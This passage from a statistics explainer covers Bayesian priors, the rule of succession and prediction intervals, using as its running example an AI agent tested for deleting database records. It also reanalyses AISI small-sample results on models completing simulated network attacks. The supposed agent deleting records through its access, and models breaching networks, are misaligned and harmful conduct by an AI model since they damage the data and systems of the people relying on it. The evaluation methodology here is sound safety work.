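Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen have argued for the uniform prior in a series of papers on zero counts. Kerman reports that their 2008 paper, *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, used examples to show how priors with a parameter below 1 can have too much influence on the posterior.

After ten clean runs, the likelihood, (1 − θ)¹⁰, is already highest at zero. Any Beta prior with a below 1 has a density that rises without limit as θ approaches zero, so it pushes the posterior further toward zero, and there are no observed events to counteract it. The Jeffreys prior puts 6.4% probability on rates below 1% before any trial, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. The final bound is therefore reassuring partly because of a prior that is supposed to contain no information. Tuyl et al.'s *Consensus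 priors for multinomial and binomial ratios* (2016) extends the criticism to other models at the extremes of their parameter ranges.

The uniform prior also agrees better with methods that use no prior, as the bounds for ten clean runs showed. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, conclude that variants of the rule of three support the uniform prior over the other defaults. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, makes a similar case for trials with several possible outcomes, and attributes the uniform prior there to Jeffreys himself.

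Kerman answers that the uniform prior looks cautious only because it pulls every estimate towards 50%. By that standard, a Beta(2, 2) prior would be even more cautious, yet nobody proposes it as a default for rare events. He has a point about estimates, since the 8.3% estimate after ten clean runs comes entirely from the prior mean. But Tuyl and his colleagues have the better case for an upper bound on a clean record, because an evaluator who chooses the uniform prior is unlikely to be accused of assuming the safety that the test was meant to establish.

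### Some probability on a rate of exactly zero

Every Beta prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly zero, and no number of clean runs can change that. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates the problem with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but a uniform prior would still give zero probability to the claim that there are no exceptions. Jeffreys thought that nobody's beliefs worked like this, and that a general law needed its own share of the prior probability.

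J. B. S. Haldane, after whom the Beta(0, 0) prior is also named, worked out such a prior in 1932. It puts probability ½ on θ = 0 and spreads the other ½ uniformly over all rates. If θ = 0, a clean record is certain. If θ comes from the uniform part, the probability of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1). The clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of zero by n + 1, and

P(θ = 0 after n clean runs) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

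After n clean runs, the probability that θ is not zero is 1/(n + 2). If θ is not zero, the probability of an event in the next run is also 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The overall probability of an event in the next run is the product, 1/(n + 2)². After ten clean runs, the probability that the event never happens is 11/12, or 91.7%, and the probability that it happens in the next run is 1/144, or 0.7%. With the uniform prior alone, the probability of an event in the next run is 8.3%.

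If the evaluator starts with probability q on zero instead of ½, the probability of an event in the next run is

(1 − q)/((n + 2)(nq + 1)).

Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected this formula. Haldane's published version has 1 in place of 1 − q, so it gives the event a positive probability even when q = 1 and the event is impossible. The result depends heavily on q:

| Prior probability that θ = 0 | After ten clean runs | Event in the next run |
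|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.08% |

Jeffreys proposed a similar prior for finite populations, with extra probability on the event never happening and on it always happening. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) shows that if each extreme gets an extra quarter of the probability, then after n clean runs the probability that the whole population has a perfect record approaches (n + 1)/(n + 3) as the population grows. After ten clean runs, this limit is 84.6%. The paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen otherwise defend the uniform prior, but they accept that extra probability at the extremes may be needed. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), they propose their own way of adding probability at zero when no event has occurred.

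Whether such a prior makes sense for an agent depends on what would make the event impossible. If the database rejects every deletion from the agent's account, θ may really be zero, and the evaluator can ask how likely it is that someone configured the account correctly. Without such a barrier, a model whose output is partly random will usually have some chance, however small, of producing the harmful command. The evaluator may then want "zero" to stand for "practically zero". This approximation is harmless for predicting the next ten runs but not for predicting a million uses, in which a rate of one in 100,000 would produce about ten deletions. Ten clean runs provide almost no evidence for distinguishing that rate from zero, because their likelihood is 0.9999 at that rate and 1 at zero.

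A single event reduces the probability that the rate is zero to nothing. If the eleventh run ends in a deletion, the estimate for the next run rises from 0.7% to 15.4%, which is the estimate a uniform prior gives after one event in eleven runs.

### The argument against default priors

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Robert Winkler, James Smith and Dennis Fryback reject the search for a default prior. The usual defaults lead to nearly the same conclusion in most problems, but not when no event has occurred. After ten trials without an event, varying a in a Beta(a, a) prior between 0 and 1 moves the 95% upper bound from almost zero to 23.8%. After twenty, the bound can still be as high as 13.3%. An analyst who picks one of these priors has therefore made a substantive choice and cannot call the result objective.

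Winkler and colleagues add that none of the default priors describes what anyone believes. By symmetry, each puts half its probability on rates above 50%. For the X-ray contrast agent in their example, that would mean a 50% chance that most patients have a serious reaction. Doctors knew enough to rule this out before treating any patients, so Winkler and colleagues conclude that the prior should include that knowledge.

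A deliberately pessimistic bound can distort a choice between two agents, just as it can mislead a later decision in the same paper's example of the newborn's screening test. Suppose a company's current agent has a well-established event rate of 10%, and a possible replacement has completed ten clean runs. If the company compares 10% with the replacement's exact upper bound of 25.9%, it keeps the current agent and expects 100 deletions in the next thousand runs. Under the uniform prior, which does not favor the replacement, the replacement's posterior mean is 8.3%, or 83 expected deletions. If harm is proportional to the number of deletions, the cautious rule has selected the agent expected to do more harm. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole posterior, so that readers can use the part relevant to each decision.

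Their own informative prior shows how hard this can be. They set the prior mean for the new contrast agent at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and judged that there was a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times the old risk. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

The estimate falls sevenfold, which is suspicious. If the new agent had the same risk as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so the clean record was only weak evidence that its risk is lower. Most of the fall comes from the value of a, 0.042, which makes this prior behave much like Haldane's near zero. Kerman examined a nearly identical prior for another trial and found that more than one Beta distribution can have the same mean and 95% point. For the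 contrast agent, roughly Beta(0.224, 149) fits the same two judgments and gives a posterior mean of 0.07%, three times as high as the first prior gives. An evaluator who builds a prior this way should calculate the posterior for several possible results before the test and ask whether each is believable.

### Building a prior from earlier models

Evaluators rarely know as little as the default priors assume. They have often run the same test on an earlier version of the agent. Suppose the earlier version deleted records in 2 of 200 runs, a share p of 1%. One way to use this is to treat it as m earlier trials and add them to a default prior:

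Beta(a₀ + mp, a₀ + m(1 − p)),

where a₀ is 1 for the uniform prior and ⅓ for the neutral one. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes the uniform version for engineers who have simulations or earlier experiments but few tests of the finished system. The number m is the *effective sample size*. It need not equal the 200 runs actually made, and Kerman advises making it smaller because the new system may differ from the old.

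| Weight on the 200 earlier runs | Uniform base, after 0 of 10 | Neutral base, after 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0) | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| One tenth (m = 20) | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Full (m = 200) | 1.4% | 1.1% |

When data from the earlier version get full weight, the ten new runs barely change the forecast, which essentially describes the earlier version. With a uniform base, the mean was already 1.5% before the new runs. A very small m has the opposite problem. Kerman shows that a neutral-based prior with p = 1% and m = 1 still gives a 77% probability to rates above 1%, because one pseudo-trial is too little information to establish that events are rare.

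If the evaluator has tested several earlier models, the differences between them can determine m. Let μ be the average of their event rates and s the standard deviation of those rates from model to model. The Beta distribution with that mean and spread has

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1.

If the earlier models' rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then a + b = 18 and the prior is Beta(0.9, 17.1). Ten clean runs lower the mean from 5% to 3.2%. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, a + b is about 118 and the same runs lower the mean only to 4.6%. The standard deviation in the formula is that of the true rates. Observed shares from short tests vary more than the true rates because they also differ by chance, so an evaluator who uses their spread uncorrected gives the earlier models too little weight.

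All of this assumes that the new agent belongs to the same group as the old ones. That assumption fails if the test changes, even if the model stays the same, or if the reason for the clean runs changes. For example, if an earlier model never deleted anything because it could not work out how to use the database, its record is no evidence of how a successor that can use it will behave. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a long series of failures by weaker models is an especially poor basis for forecasting how a stronger one will do. Earlier results can also mislead if the developer chose which ones to share or trained the new model on the test.

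The evaluator will seldom detect the mistake from the new runs. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 5%, ten runs will still all be clean 60% of the time, and the evaluator will then report a low rate based mostly on the old agent. Botts finds no consistent choice of priors in engineering reliability studies either, and lists three. Rewritten for the failure rate, they are Beta(1, 3), Beta(0.8, 7.2) and Beta(0.5, 27.3). Each may have suited its own system, but after the same ten clean runs they give posterior means of 7.1%, 4.4% and 1.3%.

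### A test on public evaluation records

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested whether a large archive of old results improves predictions from a few new ones. They built their method for a competition in which a program predicts whether an AI system will succeed on items from an unseen benchmark, after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 observed outcomes.

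The prior mean came from about 17.7 million public responses. For a model with enough records on other benchmarks, it was the model's average success rate on them, counting each benchmark equally. For other models, it was an overall average. The Beta prior had a weight, a + b, of 2 and was then updated. A replay of the same observed outcomes with other means and with weights from 0.5 to 32 tested how much the prior mattered. The replay covered 79 system–benchmark pairs, each with eight random selections of outcomes, and left the target benchmark's own family out of the prior.

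The measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The middle column of the table is a weighted average over the six sample sizes.

| Prior mean | Prior weight | Average score | Score after 31 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public records | 0.5 | 0.2082 | 0.174 |
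| From public records | 1 | 0.2024 | 0.174 |
| From public records | 2 | 0.2002 | 0.174 |
| From public records | 8 | 0.2094 | 0.176 |
| From public records | 32 | 0.2288 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.174 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2420 | 0.175 |

The uniform prior, which has mean 0.5 and weight 2, did slightly better on average than the prior built from millions of responses in the public records. With no outcomes observed, the public-records prior scored 0.253, a little worse than always predicting 50%. Heavy priors did clearly worse, and at weight 32 they were still behind after 31 outcomes. A light prior with a bad mean scored worse early on, but after 31 outcomes, starting from 0.1 instead of 0.5 made almost no difference to the score.

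The archive had little chance to help, because 46 of the 79 pairs had too few matching records. For those pairs, the method used the overall average, which was about 0.5 in the version Ergun and colleagues released. They also tuned their method on these same 79 pairs and call the results exploratory. The study is good evidence against giving heavy weight to results from unrelated benchmarks, but it provides much less evidence about a prior based on the same safety test of an agent's previous version.

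The Brier score doesn't show which prior to use for rare harms, because errors in predicting them barely change the score. Predicting r when the true rate is q adds an expected penalty of (r − q)². For a deletion that occurs once in a thousand runs, the uniform prior's prediction of 8.3% after ten clean runs adds 0.007, and the neutral prior's 3.1% adds 0.001. Predicting that the deletion will never happen adds only 0.000001, so this forecast gets the best expected score of the three, even though it would leave a company unprepared.

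## Predicting the next pass/fail runs, and how many trials that takes

A posterior for θ describes the agent's event rate, but a company about to give the agent ten more tasks wants to know how many deletions to expect. To predict that number, the evaluator has to average over all the rates the posterior still allows.

### The Beta–binomial distribution

If the evaluator knew θ, the number of events in m future runs, Y, would follow the *binomial distribution*,

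P(Y = y given θ) = C(m, y) θʸ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ʸ,

where C(m, y) counts the ways of choosing which y of the m runs contain the event. The evaluator has only a posterior, Beta(α, β), with α = a + k and β = b + n − k. Its density is θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1) divided by B(α, β), the *Beta function*, which is the area under that curve between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, and integrating over θ gives the area under another curve of the same kind:

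P(Y = y) = C(m, y) × B(α + y, β + m − y)/B(α, β).

This is the *Beta–binomial distribution*. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, a study of safety-critical software, Littlewood and Wright (1995) give the same average for a prior of any shape. With a Beta prior, the integral has an exact solution.

With a uniform prior and ten clean runs, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(1, 11). The table compares its forecast for the next ten runs with that of a common shortcut, which treats the posterior mean of 8.3% as the true rate.

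| Events in the next ten runs | Beta–binomial | Binomial with θ fixed at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 41.9% |
| 1 | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| 4 or more | 3.5% | 0.7% |

Both columns average 0.83 events, but the shortcut understates the chance of four or more events by a factor of five and also understates the chance of none. Fixing θ at zero, the observed share, is worse because it rules out events in any number of future runs.

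A 95% predictive interval that starts at zero runs from 0 to 3 events under the Beta–binomial and from 0 to 2 under the shortcut. For the next hundred runs, the intervals are 0 to 25 and 0 to 13. The shortcut gets worse because the variance of the count has two parts:

Var(Y) = m × E[θ(1 − θ)] + m² × Var(θ),

where E means the average over the posterior. The first part is the scatter that would remain if the evaluator knew the rate, and it grows in proportion to m. The other part comes from not knowing the rate, and it grows with the square of m. After ten clean runs, uncertainty about θ accounts for 45% of the variance in a forecast of ten runs and 89% in a forecast of a hundred.

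### The rule of succession

For a single future run, m = 1, the formula becomes very simple. Since B(α + 1, β) equals B(α, β) × α/(α + β), the probability of an event in the next run is α/(α + β), which is the posterior mean. Under the uniform prior, this is

P(event in the next run) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. The Jeffreys version is (k + ½)/(n + 1). For ten runs with no failures, Laplace's rule gives 8.3% and the Jeffreys version gives 4.5%.

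Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took 5,000 years of sunrises without exception, about 1.8 million days, and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. Critics ridiculed the calculation, although Laplace had added that anyone who understood the cause of day and night should be far more confident. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count of past results. An evaluator who has also read the database's permission settings knows more about the next run than someone who has seen only the ten results.

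Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the rule to software development methods. If a method has been used n times and every product has met an extreme reliability target, then for someone who began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next product will meet the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, the sixth product still has a one-in-seven chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and because developers seldom have data showing that their earlier products met such a target.

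### Several clean runs in a row

The rule of succession also gives the probability that the next m runs will all be clean. After n clean runs, the next one is clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the record has grown to n + 1 clean runs, and the one after that is clean with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3). In the product of m such fractions, each numerator cancels the previous denominator:

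P(m more clean runs) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After ten clean runs, the probability that the next ten will also be clean is 11/21, or 52.4%, as in the table. The shortcut gives 41.9% because it raises the first fraction, 11/12, to the tenth power, which leaves out what the evaluator would learn from each additional clean run.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the fractions are (n + ½)/(n + 1), (n + 1½)/(n + 2) and so on. They don't cancel, but their product is very close to

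√((n + ¼)/(n + m + ¼)),

or roughly the square root of n/(n + m). For ten clean runs, the two priors give these forecasts:

| Further runs, m | All clean, uniform prior | All clean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 26.8% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 30.5% |

The two priors' forecasts for the next run differ by four percentage points, too little to change most decisions. For the next hundred runs, the Jeffreys forecast is three times the uniform one. The gap widens because the probability of m further clean runs under a Beta(a, a) prior is roughly (n/(n + m))^a. The ratio n/(n + m) is close to 1 when m is small compared with n, so a has little effect, but the ratio shrinks as m grows, and a matters a great deal once m is much larger than n.

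### Even odds of an equal period without failure

Littlewood and Strigini's paper is best known for its result about what an observer can conclude from the best possible test outcome, a long period of operation with no failures. They were writing about software in aircraft, railways and power stations, where the requirements can be extreme. For civil airliners, they quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation.

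They measure testing in hours instead of runs and assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate λ. The prior for λ is a Gamma(a, b) distribution, which does the same job for a rate per hour that a Beta prior does for a share of runs. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they first consider letting both a and b shrink to zero. Without an observed failure, this breaks down just as Haldane's prior does. They use a flat prior for λ instead, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula reduces to

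t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is exactly one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to get even odds that it will run for another billion.

After n pass/fail runs with no failures, the uniform prior gives even odds that the next n + 1 runs will all pass, so ten clean runs give even odds of eleven more. The Jeffreys prior roughly triples this horizon. Under that prior, the probability that the next m runs all pass is about √(n/(n + m)), which falls to one half when m is about 3n. After ten clean runs, the probability therefore stays above one half for up to 30 more. Kerman's neutral prior, with a = ⅓, extends the horizon to about 7n, or 70 runs after ten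 clean ones.

Littlewood and Strigini expected objections to their uniform prior, which they called rather unrealistic. They answered that quibbles about how to represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. This is convincing for airliners, because a factor of three or seven makes no practical difference when a million times more evidence is needed. It is less convincing for a small safety test. If a company plans a trial of 25 tasks after ten clean runs, a deletion during the trial is more likely than not under the uniform prior but less likely than not under the Jeffreys prior.

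They also calculated how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to reach a strong conclusion from a short test. In their example, the observer must conclude that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours after seeing it run for a thousand hours without a failure. One prior that leads to this conclusion has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. This prior already gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test adds only about four percentage points. For priors with a larger a, the test adds even less.

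In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their original paper and found that its basic message still held, even though cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With more test data, other doubts become more important, such as whether the software that runs and scores the tests is trustworthy. What an evaluator can show by testing depends on the claim, the confidence required and how much testing someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini think it would be absurd to apply one fixed limit to every system, and they corrected other writers who had wrongly credited them with setting such a limit, often at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

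### When a predictive interval is informative

Any set of trials produces a predictive interval, including a set too small to be useful. An interval of 0 to 10 events in the next ten runs is always correct and of no help to anyone. Call a predictive interval *informative* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is clearly narrower than the interval that the prior gave before any trials.
2. It excludes at least one outcome that would change the decision.
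3. It still excludes that outcome under other reasonable priors.

Ten runs without a failure narrow the 95% prediction interval for the number of failures in the next ten runs from 0–10 to 0–3. The interval starts at 0–10 because the uniform prior makes all eleven counts equally likely, so a 95% interval has to include every one of them.

Whether that helps depends on the decision. Suppose the deletions are easy to reverse, and the company would withdraw the agent only if half or more of its tasks ended in one. Ten runs were then enough, because the interval excludes five or more deletions. The Jeffreys and neutral priors both give 0 to 2, so the conclusion does not depend on which default the evaluator chose. If a company would withdraw the agent after a single deletion, the same interval does not settle the decision, because it contains both 0 and 1.

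The choice of prior can also determine whether an interval excludes the outcome that matters. Suppose the agent will do a hundred tasks and 20 deletions would be intolerable. After ten clean runs, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% interval of 0 to 18 deletions, which excludes 20. The uniform prior gives 0 to 25, and the probability of 20 or more deletions is 10%. An evaluator who reported only the Jeffreys interval would be presenting a choice of prior as a test result. The evaluator should instead report that ten runs do not settle whether the agent will stay below 20 deletions.

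The condition about the decision requires the evaluator to ask, before looking at the results, what count would lead to a different choice. Without an answer, no one can judge whether an interval is narrow enough or how many runs the test should have.

### How many clean runs a forecast needs

Suppose that an evaluator wants a 95% probability that the next m runs will all be clean. Under the uniform prior, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) must be at least 0.95, and rearranging gives

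n ≥ 19m − 1.

Under the Jeffreys prior, (n + ¼)/(n + m + ¼) must be at least 0.95², or 0.9025, which gives n ≥ 9.26m − ¼. Under the neutral prior, n must be at least about 6m.

| Further clean runs to predict, m | Uniform | Jeffreys | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 189 | 93 | 61 |
| 100 | 1,899 | 926 | 602 |

Under the Jeffreys and neutral priors, but not the uniform prior, ten clean runs are enough to forecast with 95% probability that the next run will be clean. They are far too few to forecast ten more clean runs with that probability under any of the three. The required number grows in proportion to m, so predicting ten times as many runs takes about ten times as much testing.

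Higher confidence also requires more clean runs. Under a uniform prior, predicting that the next m runs will all be clean with probability c requires mc/(1 − c) − 1 clean runs already observed. For the next ten runs, that is 89 at 90% confidence, 189 at 95% and 989 at 99%. These figures apply to forecasting a clean series, whereas sample sizes based on likelihood ratios, such as Kaur's, are for weighing the evidence for one event rate against another.

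All these numbers assume that no event occurs, and the evaluator can't count on that. An agent with a true event rate of 1% has only a 15% chance of getting through 189 runs without one. With one event in n runs, the probability of m further clean runs under the uniform prior is

n(n + 1)/((n + m)(n + m + 1)).

For m = 10, this reaches 95% only at n = 385. A single event therefore roughly doubles the length of the test.

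### Choosing the number of runs before the test

A plan should account for all the results the test might produce and how likely each is. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they choose the size of a trial. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, give the example of a drug for high blood pressure. The conventional method assumes the smallest effect worth detecting, a fall of 5 mmHg, and needs about 190 patients per group. If earlier research suggests the true effect is nearer 10 mmHg, a method that averages over plausible effects needs fewer patients for the same average chance of success.

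Suppose the company will start a ten-task pilot of the agent if the evaluator can give at least an 80% probability that all ten tasks will be clean. The evaluator has agreed to use the uniform prior so that the verdict doesn't depend on other models' records. Under that prior, the agent passes with no events in 39 runs, one event in 85 runs, or two events in 130 runs.

A ten-run test cannot meet this standard, because even ten passes give a probability of only 52%. The evaluator can calculate this before the first run.

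To choose among longer tests, the evaluator needs to predict their results. The uniform prior is too pessimistic for this, since it gives the agent only a 1 in 40 chance of completing 39 clean runs. A prior that reflects what the evaluator expects is better, such as the Beta(0.9, 17.1) prior from the earlier example, which is based on previous models with an average event rate of 5%. With this prior, and the planned number of runs in place of m, the Beta–binomial formula gives the probability of every possible result.

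| Planned runs | Events allowed | Chance that the agent passes | Share of passing agents with too high a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 34% | 25% |
| 84 | 0 | 20% | 9% |
| 85 | 1 | 35% | 18% |
| 130 | 2 | 36% | 15% |

An event rate above 2.2% counts as "too high" because it gives the agent less than an 80% chance of completing ten clean runs. A test of 84 runs is much harder to pass than one of 39 because it gives the agent 45 more opportunities to fail and still allows no events. Adding one more run lets the evaluator allow one event, which raises the chance of passing from 20% to 35%.

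Longer tests raise the chance of passing only slightly above this. Under the Beta(0.9, 17.1) prior, the agent's rate has about a 37% chance of being 2.2% or lower, and the chance of passing approaches that figure as the test gets longer. The extra runs mainly reduce mistakes. A quarter of the agents that pass the 39-run test have too high a rate, compared with 15% of those that pass the 130-run test. Whether that is worth 91 more runs depends on the cost of each run and how much harm an agent could do in the pilot.

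The evaluator can often save runs by checking the results as they arrive. In the 85-run test, a second event settles the outcome, so the evaluator can stop there. Sokolova and colleagues describe a cancer trial, CALGB 49907, which used predictive probabilities in this way and stopped enrolling at 633 patients instead of 1,800. In their own simulations, a utility calculation that valued small samples too highly selected a design that needed only 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs, but was considerably worse at detecting treatments that worked.

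### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack

AISI's tests of hacking ability show how much can be inferred from ten runs when the event, here a completed attack, occurs in some of them. The 32-step attack takes place on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where the AI model starts with a foothold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, passing nine milestones on the way.

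In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development) had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

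It is natural to read these figures as a doubling in capability between the two checkpoints. One way to check is to forecast what the older checkpoint would have done in ten more attempts. Three events in ten runs turn a uniform prior into Beta(4, 8), and the Beta–binomial formula gives:

| Completed attacks in the next ten | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 1 or 2 | 31.2% |
| 3 | 19.5% |
| 4 or 5 | 29.6% |
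| 6 or 7 | 11.9% |
| 8 or more | 2.3% |

If AISI had tested the older checkpoint again, the 95% predictive interval for its score would have been 0 to 7, with a 14% probability of matching or beating the newer checkpoint's score of six. The Jeffreys prior gives the same interval and a probability of 13%. The choice between these priors matters much less here than after a clean record, because three events and seven failures outweigh either prior. Treating 30% as the known rate would have lowered the probability to 5% and made the improvement look better established than it is.

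The 14% is the probability of a score this high if nothing had changed, not the probability that the two checkpoints are equally capable. To find the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher completion rate, the evaluator needs a posterior for each rate. With separate uniform priors, these are Beta(4, 8) and Beta(7, 5), and the newer checkpoint's rate has a 90% probability of being higher. The expected difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 19. Fisher's exact test, a standard frequentist comparison of two shares, gives an 18% chance of a split at least this favourable to the newer checkpoint if the rates were equal. An improvement is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. If the same shares had come from 20 attempts each, the probability of an improvement would have been about 97%.

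Separate uniform priors are open to question here. Sokolova and colleagues point out that, before any data, they imply a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points for the difference between two rates, and object to this for drugs, whose effects are usually small. Two checkpoints of one model also probably have more in common than two unrelated systems, and a prior that reflected this would bring the estimated difference closer to zero. But developers keep training a model to improve it, which is a reason to expect the newer checkpoint to be better even without a test.

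AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what the best systems can do. Besides the scores on The Last Ones, it had results from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had never completed. If the older checkpoint also made ten attempts there, the uniform prior would give a 9% probability of three or more completions in the next ten, and the Jeffreys prior 4%. Higher scores on both networks are stronger evidence of a real improvement than a higher score on either one alone.

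GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos checkpoint both completed 3 of 10 attempts, but this does not show that they are equally capable. With a separate uniform prior on each model's completion rate, the probability that the two rates differ by more than 20 percentage points is about 28%.

A result of three completed attacks in ten attempts is enough for other decisions. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, and the probability that the older checkpoint would complete at least one attack in ten further attempts is 94% under the uniform prior and 93% under the Jeffreys prior. This forecast covers further attempts at the same simulated network, which, as AISI notes, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

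Small samples can also settle a comparison when the difference is large enough. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, the probability of three straight failures is only 0.2% under the uniform prior, so even three failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been strong evidence that it was the weaker model. But the probability that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed in all of its next ten attempts is still only 57% under the uniform prior and 74% under the Jeffreys prior.

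## Predicting the score of the next run, and how many trials that takes

A pass/fail count doesn't distinguish a clean run in which the agent nearly deleted a record from one in which it never accessed the database. Many tests record a number that keeps some of this information, such as a severity score or the count of steps completed. Suppose the evaluator grades each of the ten clean runs from 0 to 100 for how close the agent came to a deletion, where 100 means a deletion occurred. The grades average 30, with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator wants to predict the grade of the eleventh run.

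### The Student-t predictive distribution

The usual calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an unknown mean μ and an unknown standard deviation σ. Let x̄ be the average of the n observed scores, s their sample standard deviation and Y the next score. Y scatters around μ with variance σ², and x̄ misses μ by a random error with variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so their variances add:

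Var(Y − x̄) = σ²(1 + 1/n).

If the evaluator knew σ, the 95% predictive interval would be x̄ ± 1.96σ√(1 + 1/n), and more data would shrink only the 1/n term. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) work through this simpler case in *The Bayesian Way*.

In practice the evaluator has to use s in place of σ, and s is itself uncertain because it comes from the same few runs. The ratio

T = (Y − x̄)/(s√(1 + 1/n))

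therefore has heavier tails than a normal distribution. It follows *Student's t distribution* with n − 1 *degrees of freedom*, the number of deviations from x̄ that can vary freely, given that all n must add up to zero. The distribution of T does not depend on μ or σ, so the evaluator can solve for Y and get the 95% interval

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. For ten runs t is 2.26, and the interval for the next grade is 30 ± 23.7, or about 6 to 54. The 95% confidence interval for the *mean* grade, x̄ ± t × s/√n, is only 23 to 37. Anyone who took that range as a forecast of the next grade would be wrong about half the time.

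R. A. Fisher derived this interval in 1935, and Proschan introduced the name "prediction interval" in 1953 (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020, *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*). If the scores are normally distributed, it contains the next score in exactly 95% of repeated samples, whatever μ and σ are. The shortcut x̄ ± 1.96s treats x̄ and s as the true mean and standard deviation, so its coverage is only 85% with five runs, 91% with ten and 93% with twenty. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' result that the coverage error of such shortcuts shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

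### Why most of the gain comes by the fifth run

The width of the interval depends on s and on a multiplier that the evaluator can look up before any testing.

| Runs, n | t | Multiplier of s for the next score | Multiplier of s for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
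| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |

Going from two runs to five achieves 92% of the narrowing that more testing can bring, almost entirely because t is smaller. With two runs, s depends on a single difference, which can be tiny by luck. One time in ten, s is less than an eighth of the true σ, and t has to be huge to allow for that. With five runs, s is less than about half of σ one time in ten, so t can be much smaller. The remaining width is mostly the scatter of single scores, which more testing can't remove.

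Extra runs still make the interval more dependable. With five runs, the half-width 3.0s falls between 1.3σ and 4.7σ in 90% of tests. An interval at the short end of that range contains at most 80% of future scores, and the evaluator cannot tell when this has happened. With twenty runs, the range is 1.6σ to 2.7σ.

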